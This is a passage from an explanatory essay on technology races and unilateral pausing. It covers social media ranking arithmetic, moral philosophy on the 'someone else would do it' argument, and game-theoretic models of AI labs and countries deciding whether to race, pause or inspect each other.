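# Race dynamics and the difficulty of unilaterally pausing deployed technologies

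## The argument that a company which stops will be replaced

In a technology race, each developer gains by moving ahead of the others, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Social networks race for people's time, and AI companies race to build more capable models. If a developer or its critics come to believe that its product is harmful, the developer could stop unilaterally, while its rivals remain free to continue. Developers often respond with the replacement argument, which holds that stopping would achieve nothing, or would do harm, because rivals would supply whatever the stopping firm gave up. Arms exporters and weapons scientists relied on this argument long before social media existed. In July 2026, the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that employees of the leading AI companies had signed a petition acknowledging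 that no single lab could realistically slow down alone.

A firm can stop in more than one way. A pause temporarily halts further development but leaves existing products in use. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of an AI pause means that companies would slow the training of new models while the chatbots people already use kept running. A withdrawal takes a product away from some or all of its users, as when a social network closes its service to children. A rollback returns a product to an earlier or less engaging design. After a withdrawal, the people who lose the product must find something else to do that same day. After a pause, nobody has to leave, and any loss of users comes later, as rivals' products improve. After a rollback, people stay unless the changed design bores them.

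### How a feed ranks posts

Much of the dispute about stopping concerns recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the items each user sees on services such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes three ways in which posts can reach people. In a subscription model, users see what the accounts they follow have posted. In a network model, they also see posts that those accounts reshare. In an algorithmic model, they see the posts that the software predicts they are most likely to engage with, whoever wrote them. Large platforms mix the three, and they tend to rank even the posts of followed accounts. A chronological feed instead shows the newest posts first. The order matters because most people never reach the end of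 their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in theirs.

Engagement means measured use, such as clicks, comments, time spent and return visits. Platforms rank posts by it partly because they have nothing better. A company may care about revenue or about keeping its users happy, but as Narayanan explains, neither goal helps much in deciding which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement is easier to use because the platform can immediately record whether that person engaged with each post. Companies also tune their feeds for long sessions and frequent returns because they can sell that attention to advertisers, according to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

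Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service is ranking three posts for one user. Its software predicts the chance that the user will click on each post, the chance that the user will comment, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. The company weights a click at 1, a comment at 10 and each second at 0.01.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a comment | Seconds of viewing | Score |
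|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photograph | 0.30 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60 |
| A report on the town budget | 0.20 | 0.01 | 40 | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.70 |
| A stranger's angry post about parking | 0.15 | 0.08 | 25 | 0.15 + 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.20 |

The angry post ranks first and the photograph last, although the photograph is the post this user is most likely to click. Two thirds of the angry post's score comes from comments, even though the user has only an 8% chance of commenting on it. If the company cuts the weight on comments from 10 to 1, the scores become 0.42 for the photograph, 0.61 for the budget report and 0.48 for the angry post, and the budget report moves to the top. Technically, then, a rollback can be as simple as changing one number. The obstacle, according to the replacement argument, is a rival that keeps its own weight at 10.

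Real feeds use the same arithmetic with many more terms. Twitter was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023). Under its present name, X (2026) describes the score as the sum of each predicted probability times its weight, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting. X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reported that copying a link carries 40 times the weight of a like. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which examines the same code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 0.004 for each second of viewing. Each weight multiplies a prediction about one particular viewer, so a reply that somebody else has already written does not add 5 to the post's score.

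### The five premises

People who make the replacement argument can grant that the product does harm. Their claim is about what would happen next if one firm stopped, and it rests on five premises:

1. Demand: users still want the product.
2. Supply: a rival can supply it.
3. Equal harm: the rival's version does as much harm.
4. Lost influence: the firm that stops loses its influence over the field.
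5. No followers: rivals will not follow its example.

The existence of a willing competitor is not enough to show that another seller would step in. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, the political theorist James Christensen argues that an arms exporter would first have to find out how much of which weapons the buyer wants and when, whether other suppliers can meet that demand at that time and at what price, and whether their governments might refuse or revoke the licences. Christensen adds that buyers do not usually pick a particular supplier unless it has some advantage over the others, so the starting presumption should be that a sale makes a difference.

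Much the same is true of social media feeds. Someone who spends an hour on one network when they have another on the same phone has shown they prefer the first, so if it closed, they might not spend the whole hour on the other. But people often choose a network because their friends use it, and friends can move to another one together.

To show that stopping would be futile, a firm must show that demand would continue, that rivals could meet it, that their products would do as much harm, and that no other firm would follow its example. It does not need to show that it would lose influence, since stopping could be useless even if its influence were unchanged. Showing that stopping would be harmful takes more, because total harm would not change if rivals did exactly as much harm with the users they inherited. The firm must show either that rivals' products are worse, by enough to outweigh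 any use that disappears, or that it was doing some good by staying in the market. Firms usually cite their influence as that good, but they seldom state the assumption that they were using it to make the field safer. If a firm's example had instead made its rivals more reckless, losing that influence would do good.

### How much harm a stop removes

Demand and supply come in degrees, and a single number can express how far they hold. The replacement rate, $d$, is the share of the use that the stopping firm gives up which moves to rival products. Suppose the firm gives up $Q$ hours of use, each of which did harm $h_A$, and an hour on a rival's product does harm $h_B$. The stop removes $Q h_A$ of harm and adds $d Q h_B$ elsewhere, so the net reduction is

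$$Q(h_A - d\,h_B).$$

Suppose $Q$ is 100 million hours, $d$ is 0.6, and an hour with a rival does as much harm as an hour with the company that stops. Then 60 million hours move to rivals and 40 million do not, so the harm falls by 40%.

Stopping raises total harm only if $d\,h_B > h_A$, meaning the rival's product is more than $1/d$ times as harmful. When the replacement rate $d$ is 0.6, this threshold is 1.67. Stopping would then reduce harm by 10% if the rival's product were 1.5 times as harmful, but increase harm by 20% if the product were twice as harmful. The threshold falls sharply as the replacement rate rises, from 5 at $d$ = 0.2 to 1.11 at $d$ = 0.9. At $d$ = 1, stopping raises total harm if the rival's product is even slightly more harmful.

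The claim that "our users would go to a competitor" shows only that $d$ is above zero. If an hour of use does equal harm at either firm, stopping is futile only if every hour the firm gives up moves to a rival.

If $F$ is the harm that rivals avoid by following the firm's example and $L$ is the harm that results from its lost influence, stopping reduces total harm by $Q(h_A - d\,h_B) + F - L$. Either $F$ or $L$ can outweigh the first term. In the worked case, the direct benefit equals the harm of 40 million hours. If a rival already supplies 500 million equally harmful hours and responds to the stop by making each of them 8% less harmful, the benefit doubles. If the firm's departure instead makes each of those hours 8% more harmful, the benefit falls to zero.

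The calculation for a rollback needs another term, because most users stay. A network with 1 billion hours of use might return to a duller design, lose 100 million of those hours, and make the remaining 900 million 10% less harmful. The change to the remaining hours would reduce harm by as much as eliminating 90 million of the old hours, even if a rival picked up all the hours that left. The replacement argument is therefore much weaker against a rollback than against a withdrawal, unless the older design drives most people away. With a pause, $Q$ begins at zero and grows as newer products draw users away, so a short pause may give up very little. In AI, though, the worry about pausing is mostly about who holds the lead, which hours of use don't measure.

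The formula is crude in other ways too. It leaves out the product's benefits to users. It treats every hour of use as equally harmful, though the harm of a social network may depend on how many of a user's friends are on it. The replacement rate also changes over time, since a rival that cannot serve the newcomers this week may have built something for them by next year.

### George and the weapons laboratory

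Philosophers debated the moral form of the argument in the 1970s, using weapons research as their example. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), his book with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health, and has small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the post will certainly go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the research more zealously.

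In the formula's terms, Williams sets the replacement rate at 1 and makes the replacement worse than George, so George makes things worse by refusing. The rate is 1 because there is one post and somebody will fill it. A market for attention has no fixed number of places, which is one reason to be careful about applying George's case to it.

Williams accepts the forecast and asks whether it settles what George should do. For a utilitarian, who judges acts by the state of the world that results, it obviously does. Williams traces this to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, on which people are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they bring about themselves, even when the harm comes through someone else's decision. The doctrine excludes the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", and Williams argues that this leaves no way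 to understand integrity. A utilitarian may call a refusal of this sort squeamish. Williams replies that the charge raises nothing the person had overlooked. It only invites them to treat their sense that the act is wrong as one more unpleasant experience, rather than as an indication of what is right and wrong.

It is doubtful how far Williams's argument defends a company's decision to stop. Williams was writing about how a person's projects relate to his actions, and a corporation has projects only in a loose sense. The engineers and executives who do the work are the closest counterparts to George.

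Jonathan Glover took the consequentialist side in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). His examples are British arms sales to South Africa and a scientist who works on chemical weapons because someone else would do it otherwise. Glover remarks that this excuse would cover almost anything, since there is always somebody willing to work as a hired killer. Yet he finds it very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help, because a proper description of the act has to include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. With that fact included, the question leads to the same conclusion it was meant to overturn.

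Glover's better replies rest on side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research, which the other applicants were probably not trying to find. A refusal on principle may also slightly shift colleagues' opinions, whereas candidates who failed to get the job will only complain about the shortage of posts. Refusing also leaves the scientist free to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job in order to do it slowly requires constant deception, which may be hard to confine to one part of a life. For companies, the effect on colleagues is relevant to whether rivals will also stop. The freedom to campaign is relevant to the worry about lost influence, because a firm that has left a market may be more credible about its dangers than one still selling there. Glover does not think that side effects always favour refusing. They might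 favour taking the job for a scientist with a large family, no other prospects and no standing in the profession.

Glover is particularly interested in spirals, a kind of side effect in which the number of people who act in a certain way changes how others act. For example, each person who abandons a currency lowers confidence in it, which leads more holders to abandon it. A single firm's refusal could start a similar spiral, but Glover admits that people can rarely tell beforehand where a spiral will begin or how fast it will run.

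Glover also distinguishes making no difference from making a very small one. He imagines a hundred armed bandits robbing a hundred villagers, each of whom has a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No single bandit does any villager noticeable harm, but together they take everyone's lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a company whose new ranking adds a few harmful seconds to each user's day cannot count the effect as zero.

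Glover disagrees with Williams about integrity. He takes from Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture the principle that lies may come into the world, but not through me, and objects that people who act on it keep their own hands clean while others will probably suffer for it. People can overrule a moral feeling without losing their integrity. Someone revolted by experiments on animals, for example, may consider their medical value and decide that the reaction was excessive. The principle also relies on a moral difference between doing harm and knowingly letting it happen, and Glover doubts that there is one. One can admire the people who refuse and still think that they chose wrongly. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course summary of the paper, puts his position in a sentence that depends heavily on the word "genuinely": "If your action would genuinely make no difference, it isn't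 wrong."

When Hong Kong's riot police were found to have British-made tear gas, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the point immaterial: "They could buy CS gas from the US." Christensen distinguishes a conditional exporter, who sells only when the sale should make no difference, from an unconditional one, who would sell anyway. This offers a way to test whether a seller's argument is sincere. A company that says it stays in a market only because rivals would replace it is claiming to be the conditional kind. It should therefore leave any market where they could not replace it, and should want to know its own replacement rate.

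Christensen also argues that a seller adds one harm even when another seller would have supplied the same weapons. Victims suffer an insult when they reasonably conclude that the seller did not care what its weapons would do to them. This argument fits weapons better than feeds, since many of the people a feed harms chose to open it.

Whether rivals would take over is an empirical question, and each kind of evidence bears on only some of the argument's premises. Outages and bans test demand and supply together, because they cut off one service while its rivals keep running. Trials on working platforms can measure how harmful an hour of use is and how much use falls when the design is made duller. The histories of companies that withdrew products, and the written policies of AI companies, provide evidence about influence and about whether rivals follow. Court orders show what happens when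 the firm no longer decides whether to stop. Formal models and laboratory experiments can show when a developer in a race is better off stopping, but the size of $d$ in an actual market has to be measured there.

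## Mathematical models of racing and stopping

When one firm stops, whether its rivals also stop depends partly on what stopping would be worth to them. Game theorists model this by asking what each firm would choose if it knew, or suspected, what the others would do.

### Two firms and a shared danger

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing the same risky technology. In its simplest case, each firm earns a profit of $e^{\alpha x - \beta y}$, which rises with its own level of technology, $x$, and falls with its rival's, $y$. A firm moves up one level a year while it keeps developing. Until both firms stop, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at a constant hazard rate $\lambda$, which is the chance per year that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Once both have stopped, the danger is gone and their profits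 stay constant. Both firms discount future profit at the rate $r$.

In a simplified version of the game, each firm chooses once between stopping now and continuing forever. Both start at level zero, where profit is 1 a year. If both stop, each firm's profit stays at 1 a year and has a present value of $1/r$. If one firm continues after its rival stops, its profit grows at rate $\alpha$, while discounting and the risk of disaster reduce the expected value of that profit at rate $r+\lambda$. If both continue, the rival's progress reduces each firm's growth rate by $\beta$. If a firm stops alone, its profit shrinks at rate $\beta$ and it still faces the risk of disaster. The last two columns of the table use the invented rates $\alpha = 0.10$, $\beta = 0.06$ and $r = 0.05$.

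| Outcome for the firm | Value | $\lambda = 0.08$ | $\lambda = 0.12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | $1/r$ | 20 | 20 |
| It continues, the rival stops | $1/(r+\lambda-\alpha)$ | 33.3 | 14.3 |
| Both continue | $1/(r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta)$ | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| It stops, the rival continues | $1/(r+\lambda+\beta)$ | 5.3 | 4.3 |

At a hazard of 0.08, each side does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. It gets 33.3 rather than 20 if the rival stops, and 11.1 rather than 5.3 if the rival continues. So both continue and get 11.1 each, although each would have got 20 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after the story of two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet.

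At 0.12, a firm still does better to continue if its rival continues, but it now does better to stop if its rival stops, because stopping yields 20 and continuing yields 14.3. This is a stag hunt, a game named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone, so each goes after the stag only if he expects the other to. The game has two stable outcomes, both firms stopping or both continuing, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If a firm thinks its rival will stop with probability $p$, its expected payoff is $20p + 4.3(1-p)$ from stopping and $14.3p + 7.7(1-p)$ from continuing, so stopping is the better choice once $p$ exceeds about 37%.

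The two games call for different agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm would break its promise even if it were certain its rival would keep to the deal, because cheating is worth an extra 13.3 years of current profit. The agreement needs a penalty at least that large and somebody able to impose it. In the stag hunt, the firms need only enough confidence in each other, which inspections or a visible first move might supply. An outsider sees two firms racing in either case. A chief executive's statement that the whole industry ought to slow down does little to show which game the firms are in, because firms in both games prefer a joint stop to a joint race. Asking whether the firm would stop if it knew its rival already had reveals more.

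The dilemma turns into a stag hunt when $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha$ (0.10 here), because the yearly risk of losing everything then outweighs the yearly growth that a firm gets from pushing on alone. If $\lambda$ is below $\alpha - \beta$ (0.04), both firms would rather race together than stop together, so they face no dilemma, though their racing may still be a serious problem for the public.

A firm gains nothing in either column by stopping if its rival is certain to continue. This result depends partly on the payoffs and partly on the assumption that the danger lasts as long as anyone is developing, so one firm stopping alone does not reduce it.

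### Trading safety for speed

Firms can also choose how carefully to develop AI. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the first formal model of an AI race around that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, each developer decides once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) write in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that competition leads the developers to skimp on safety, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes this worse. Developers are most tempted to skimp when they are nearly level, and less tempted as the advantage of winning shrinks.

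The 2016 model capped the harm from a disaster at the benefit of winning. Roussel and colleagues, most of whom are philosophers at KU Leuven, drop that limit and ask when two self-interested states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth $1-W$, and a catastrophe is a loss of $C$ for each state. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. The 15% figure comes from surveys of experts. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by $e^B$, where $B = 0.15/\sigma$ and $\sigma$ is the amount of uncertainty in the contest.

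When the two states are level, a state will pause alongside a paused rival if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.3}\left(1-e^{-B}\right) - 1,$$

and it will pause even while its rival races if

$$C \ge \frac{0.85\,W}{0.3}\left(e^{B}-1\right) - 1.$$

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following thresholds.

| Winner's advantage $W$ | Uncertainty $\sigma$ | Pauses if the rival pauses, for $C$ above | Pauses even if the rival races, for $C$ above |
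|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, evenly matched rivals race if the loss from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Under the old limit of $C = 1$, the first row would have allowed only racing.

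In the model, a leader can also do best by stopping alone. One example uses the first row again but gives one state enough of a lead to win 88% of the time when both race. Pausing while the other races cuts the leader's chance of winning to 62%, but it should still pause if $C$ is above about 1.4. The laggard will go on racing until $C$ reaches about 3.6. The leader's lone pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to just under 6%, because the laggard wins only 38% of the time. Between level rivals, a lone pause lowers the risk only from 15% to 12%, because the racing state then wins 82% of the time.

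How far this result can be relied on depends on $\sigma$ and $C$, and nobody has measured either. Roussel and colleagues describe $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In their equations, however, one side always wins, so $\sigma$ works more like luck, and a higher $\sigma$ makes a lead or a sprint matter less. They also argue that states have come to see losing control of AI as more costly since 2023, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. Concern has plainly grown, but $C$ measures the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of winning, and governments may have raised their estimates of that value too. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

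### Watching a rival stop

Real firms can develop for a while, watch their rivals and stop later, rather than choosing once at the start. In Fudenberg and Koh's full model, each firm chooses when to stop and cannot restart. If firms observe each other instantly and perfectly, and the hazard eventually outgrows the gain from further progress, the race always ends at a finite point.

If the hazard starts at 0.05 and grows by 10% a year, it reaches 0.10 after a little over seven years. With the profit figures from the worked game, both firms stop at that point in every equilibrium. Before that point, a firm would rather continue even if its rival had stopped. At that point, the game becomes a stag hunt, but without the usual risk of being left alone, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and want to stop too.

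With other profit formulas, the firms may stop at different times, and Fudenberg and Koh can only put bounds on how far the technology advances. The lower bound is the point where a monopolist would stop. The upper bound is the point where a firm would stop if it wrongly believed its rival's technology was frozen at today's level. That belief makes the firm as optimistic as possible about the rewards of pushing ahead, so once even this firm would stop, no firm has a reason to continue. If profit depends heavily on being ahead, the upper bound is higher, and competition can push the technology well past the monopolist's stopping point.

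A delay before the rival notices weakens the argument, because the firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime. With a hazard of 0.12 and the other rates as before, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the rival takes more than 16 years on average to notice. If every rate were ten times higher, as might suit a faster-moving industry, the limit would still be about 19 months, and a leading developer could hardly hide a complete halt for that long.

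With a shorter delay, the problem is instead that each firm would like the other to stop first. If news that a rival has stopped takes a year on average to arrive, a firm that stops first can expect 17.1, while a firm that waits for the news and then stops can expect 19.6. Fudenberg and Koh show that this waiting game carries the technology past the upper limit, though under fairly mild conditions only by an amount comparable to the delay.

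Doubt about whether the rival would stop does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but a firm that thought the danger was small would behave the same way. If news takes a year to arrive on average, a firm benefits from stopping first only if it thinks there is at least a 26% chance that the rival would reciprocate. Below that threshold, the firms race in every equilibrium and disaster is certain. Even with instant news, the threshold is 21%. The risk falls quickly above the threshold, so if each firm thinks there is an even chance that the other would reciprocate, two firms that are both in fact willing to stop have at most a 13% chance of racing for ever.

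Faster news can even do harm. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, each firm has about an 8% chance of facing a rival that would reciprocate. When news is slow, the two firms can still stop together on an agreed date, because a firm that kept going for a while to check on the other would lose more than it gained. If the average delay is below about 2.3 units of time, checking becomes worthwhile for both firms and the agreement fails. They can stop again only if the delay is below about 0.56, when the wait is short enough for one firm to stop first and let its rival respond. An inspection scheme that speeds up detection only a little could therefore leave such firms worse off than no scheme.

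### Pauses that can end

A stop in that model is permanent, so it is more like a closure than a pause. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after several AI executives had called for slower development, presents a second model in which firms can slow down, halt and resume. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed fraction $g$ of full development speed. There is danger only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, so a pause ends the danger only once the threshold catches up.

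The paper compares racing at full speed forever with a strategy called pacing. Under pacing, a leader that is not too far above the threshold waits for safety and its rival to catch up, and then both firms advance in step with safety. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the outcome depends on how it compares with two cutoffs, $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$. With the profit figures used above and safety advancing at half speed, these are 0.02 and 0.05. If the hazard is below 0.02, the firms cannot sustain pacing. Between 0.02 and 0.05, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Above 0.05, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing forever is not.

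A hazard of 0.08, which produced a prisoner's dilemma when firms could only stop for good, is high enough here to undo a permanent race. The two hazards differ slightly, since one comes from developing and the other from being ahead of safety, but the reason for the change is general. A leader that slows down can avoid the danger for a time and then resume, giving up part of its lead instead of its whole future. Even where slowing down alone is a mistake, it may be a small one. In one example from the middle range, a leader slows until its rival has caught up and then races again, while the rival races throughout. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed.

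This result depends on firms seeing what their rivals can do. AI companies often have stronger models in-house than any they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a capability and deploying it. During the lag a firm can cheat unobserved and build a lead, which is more tempting when the lag is longer. With the same figures and a hazard of 0.03, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 12 years. At 0.021, barely above the lower cutoff, the limit is just over one year. If all the rates are ten times higher, these limits fall to about 14 months and six weeks. Above a hazard of 0.05, firms can sustain pacing with any lag, because falling back into a race would be too dangerous. With hidden capabilities, however, racing is always an equilibrium as well.

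Information about a rival's progress encourages developers to cut corners in the 2016 model, but the same kind of information lets firms detect cheating early in Fudenberg and Koh's second model. Developers in the 2016 model choose only once, so they cannot later respond to what they learn about each other.

### How much danger one developer's restraint removes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), models a race among three AI labs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. At full speed, that share is 50%, the race takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the last two figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations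 rather than estimates.

The labs go faster than they would under a common rule that set one research share for everyone, for two reasons. They compete for a commercial prize, which each lab is more likely to win if it finishes early. Each lab also counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, since the other two labs bear the rest. Gan removes each of these causes in turn.

| Regime | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
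|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Because the forces multiply each other, removing it accounts for only 39% of the gap if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it adds. The average of the two is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average drops to 44%. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs will choose a 50% share, which partly determines the result. These figures support no stronger claim than that the contest accounts for about half of the gap, and possibly a good deal more.

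Gan then models one lab restraining itself alone. If it cuts its research share to the 0.06% of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. A lone stop therefore helps substantially in this model, but most of the benefit comes from Gan's assumption that each lab contributes a third of the danger. Removing one lab's share would lower the risk to about 61% even if the others did not react at all, and the rivals' slowing accounts for the last four points. With a smaller prize, the rivals might respond to a modest cut by speeding up.

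In Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced firm creates danger, so one firm stopping alone does not reduce the danger while an equally advanced rival continues. Whether this assumption fits better than one in which every firm adds risk depends on the kind of disaster. If each lab's systems could escape control independently of the others', fewer racing labs means fewer chances of an accident. If disaster comes when any lab first crosses an unknown threshold, having two labs in the race instead of three makes little difference.

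The argument against stopping alone is often about losing a lead, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how fast that would happen between two countries. A follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a steady amount $a$ each month, and copying from the leader closes a fraction $\delta$ of the remaining gap. If the leader halts when the gap is $G_0$, the follower catches up after

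$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months. Suppose the gap is 10 points, copying closes 13% of it each month, and the follower's own research adds 0.34 points. At first the follower gains about 1.64 points a month, so it seems to be six months behind. But the closer it gets, the less there is left to copy, and it takes 12 months to draw level. A leader that slows down without halting never loses its place if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, here 0.34 points a month. At 0.5 points a month the gap would settle at a little over one point.

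Gan's main scenario also uses values of six and 12 months. In it, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share Gan inferred rather than measured. A follower that relied on its own research would catch up in six months, or even sooner if it had as much computing power as the leader.

Gan next considers how a leader's restraint affects the total danger from both countries while the follower races. The result depends heavily on whether the first country to finish makes the world safe, perhaps by using its AI for defence, or the other country's race stays dangerous until it finishes too.

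| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first finisher ends the danger | Chance if both races run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with research computing moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly ceiling on the leader's own risk | 97% | 99% |

On the first assumption, a leader with a 12-month margin can greatly lower the risk by pausing alone for all 12 months. A 12-month pause by both countries would lower it only slightly further, to 27%. On the second assumption, the same unilateral pause lowers the risk by five percentage points, from 99%. The ceiling on monthly risk backfires on the first assumption, although it cuts the risk posed by the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%. It slows the leader most at the end of the race, when the systems are most dangerous, which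 lets the follower catch up.

Pausing together lets both countries go on for longer, but each then has to worry that the other is developing in secret. Gan gives them the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma: 2.5 for a joint pause, 3.2 for an undetected breakout, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances. Even fairly weak inspections can deter cheating. If inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, a breakout is worth $0.32 \times 1.0 + 0.68 \times 3.2$, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement.

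The time available for catching a cheat shrinks during the pause, however, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats later will advance faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, even though the visible gap has not changed. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive, and in Gan's example they cost more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If inspection costs half as much, the agreement is still worthwhile at about month 32 of a planned 36-month pause, and after that a cheat would have too little time to catch up before the scheduled restart. The payoffs and costs are invented, and the dates depend heavily on them, but a pause that is easy to police at first could become hard to police without either side having broken it.

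### What the models leave out

All these results depend on where the danger comes from. In the worked game, it comes from advancing the technology and vanishes when both firms stop. If it instead comes from what the firms have already built and remains at 0.12 a year after they stop, a joint stop is worth $1/(r+\lambda)$, or 5.9, instead of 20. A joint race is worth 7.7, so the firms would not stop even if they could bind each other to do so. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion in an appendix to *Racing to Ruin*. When risk persists after a stop, it can give a firm reason to hold back only if further progress would raise that risk.

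Gan attributes half the danger to advancing the technology and half to having it. A slowdown is then worthwhile only because it gives safety research more time to make existing systems less dangerous. If Gan removes this effect from the model, the racing labs would not choose to slow down, and the common rule would not require them to.

Almost all the harm from a recommender system comes from the product already in use, so pausing development would not reduce it. Most of that harm falls on users rather than the company, so the company's own hazard may be close to zero. If $\lambda$ is zero in the worked game, a joint race is worth 100 to each firm and a joint stop is worth 20. Two social networks in that position would both prefer racing to a joint stop, and would have no reason to agree to stop without liability, regulation or pressure from customers. Frontier AI is different to the extent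 that its developers fear a disaster that would ruin them too.

None of these models tracks individual customers. Profit depends on which firm is ahead, and a firm that stops developing keeps selling what it has. The equations include neither the replacement rate nor users who leave a network because their friends have left. Platform models focus on those users, but they mostly deal with markets rather than disasters.

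## Models of lock-in and of competition for attention

A product still in development has no users to lose, while an established social network has friendships, habits and advertising businesses built around it. David Collingridge described the dilemma this creates in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. A firm that stops early therefore gives up little but has weak grounds for stopping, and if it waits for better grounds, it will have much more to give up.

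### How a small lead becomes permanent

A technology can become entrenched because each new user makes it more attractive to the next. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how this leads to lock-in, where a technology stays in use because it has become hard to leave, whether or not it is the best one. In his model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person takes whichever offers the higher payoff on arrival and keeps it.

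Suppose each person gets a benefit of 10 from the technology they naturally prefer and 5 from the other, plus 2 for every earlier adopter of the one they choose. Seven people arriving in turn might then choose as follows.

| Arrival | Natural preference | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | Total for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A | 1, 0 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 10 | B | 1, 1 |
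| 3 | A | 12 | 7 | A | 2, 1 |
| 4 | A | 14 | 7 | A | 3, 1 |
| 5 | A | 16 | 7 | A | 4, 1 |
| 6 | B | 13 | 12 | A | 5, 1 |
| 7 | B | 15 | 12 | A | 6, 1 |

Once A is three adopters ahead, everyone who arrives later chooses A, even those who naturally prefer B. If the three of the same seven people who prefer B had arrived first, all seven would have chosen B. The first person to arrive raises their preferred technology's chance of eventually winning from one half to two thirds.

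The cost of reversing the outcome grows with every arrival. A payment of just over 1 would have persuaded the sixth person to choose B. The next person who prefers B would need more than 5, and after twenty further arrivals the figure is 45. By then, as Arthur pointed out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a small subsidy will not revive the excluded technology, and a large one may drive out the dominant one. He thought the most common real case was simpler than his model: people adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and by the time conditions change, they and their equipment have adapted to it. His examples include the American colour television system and the programming language FORTRAN.

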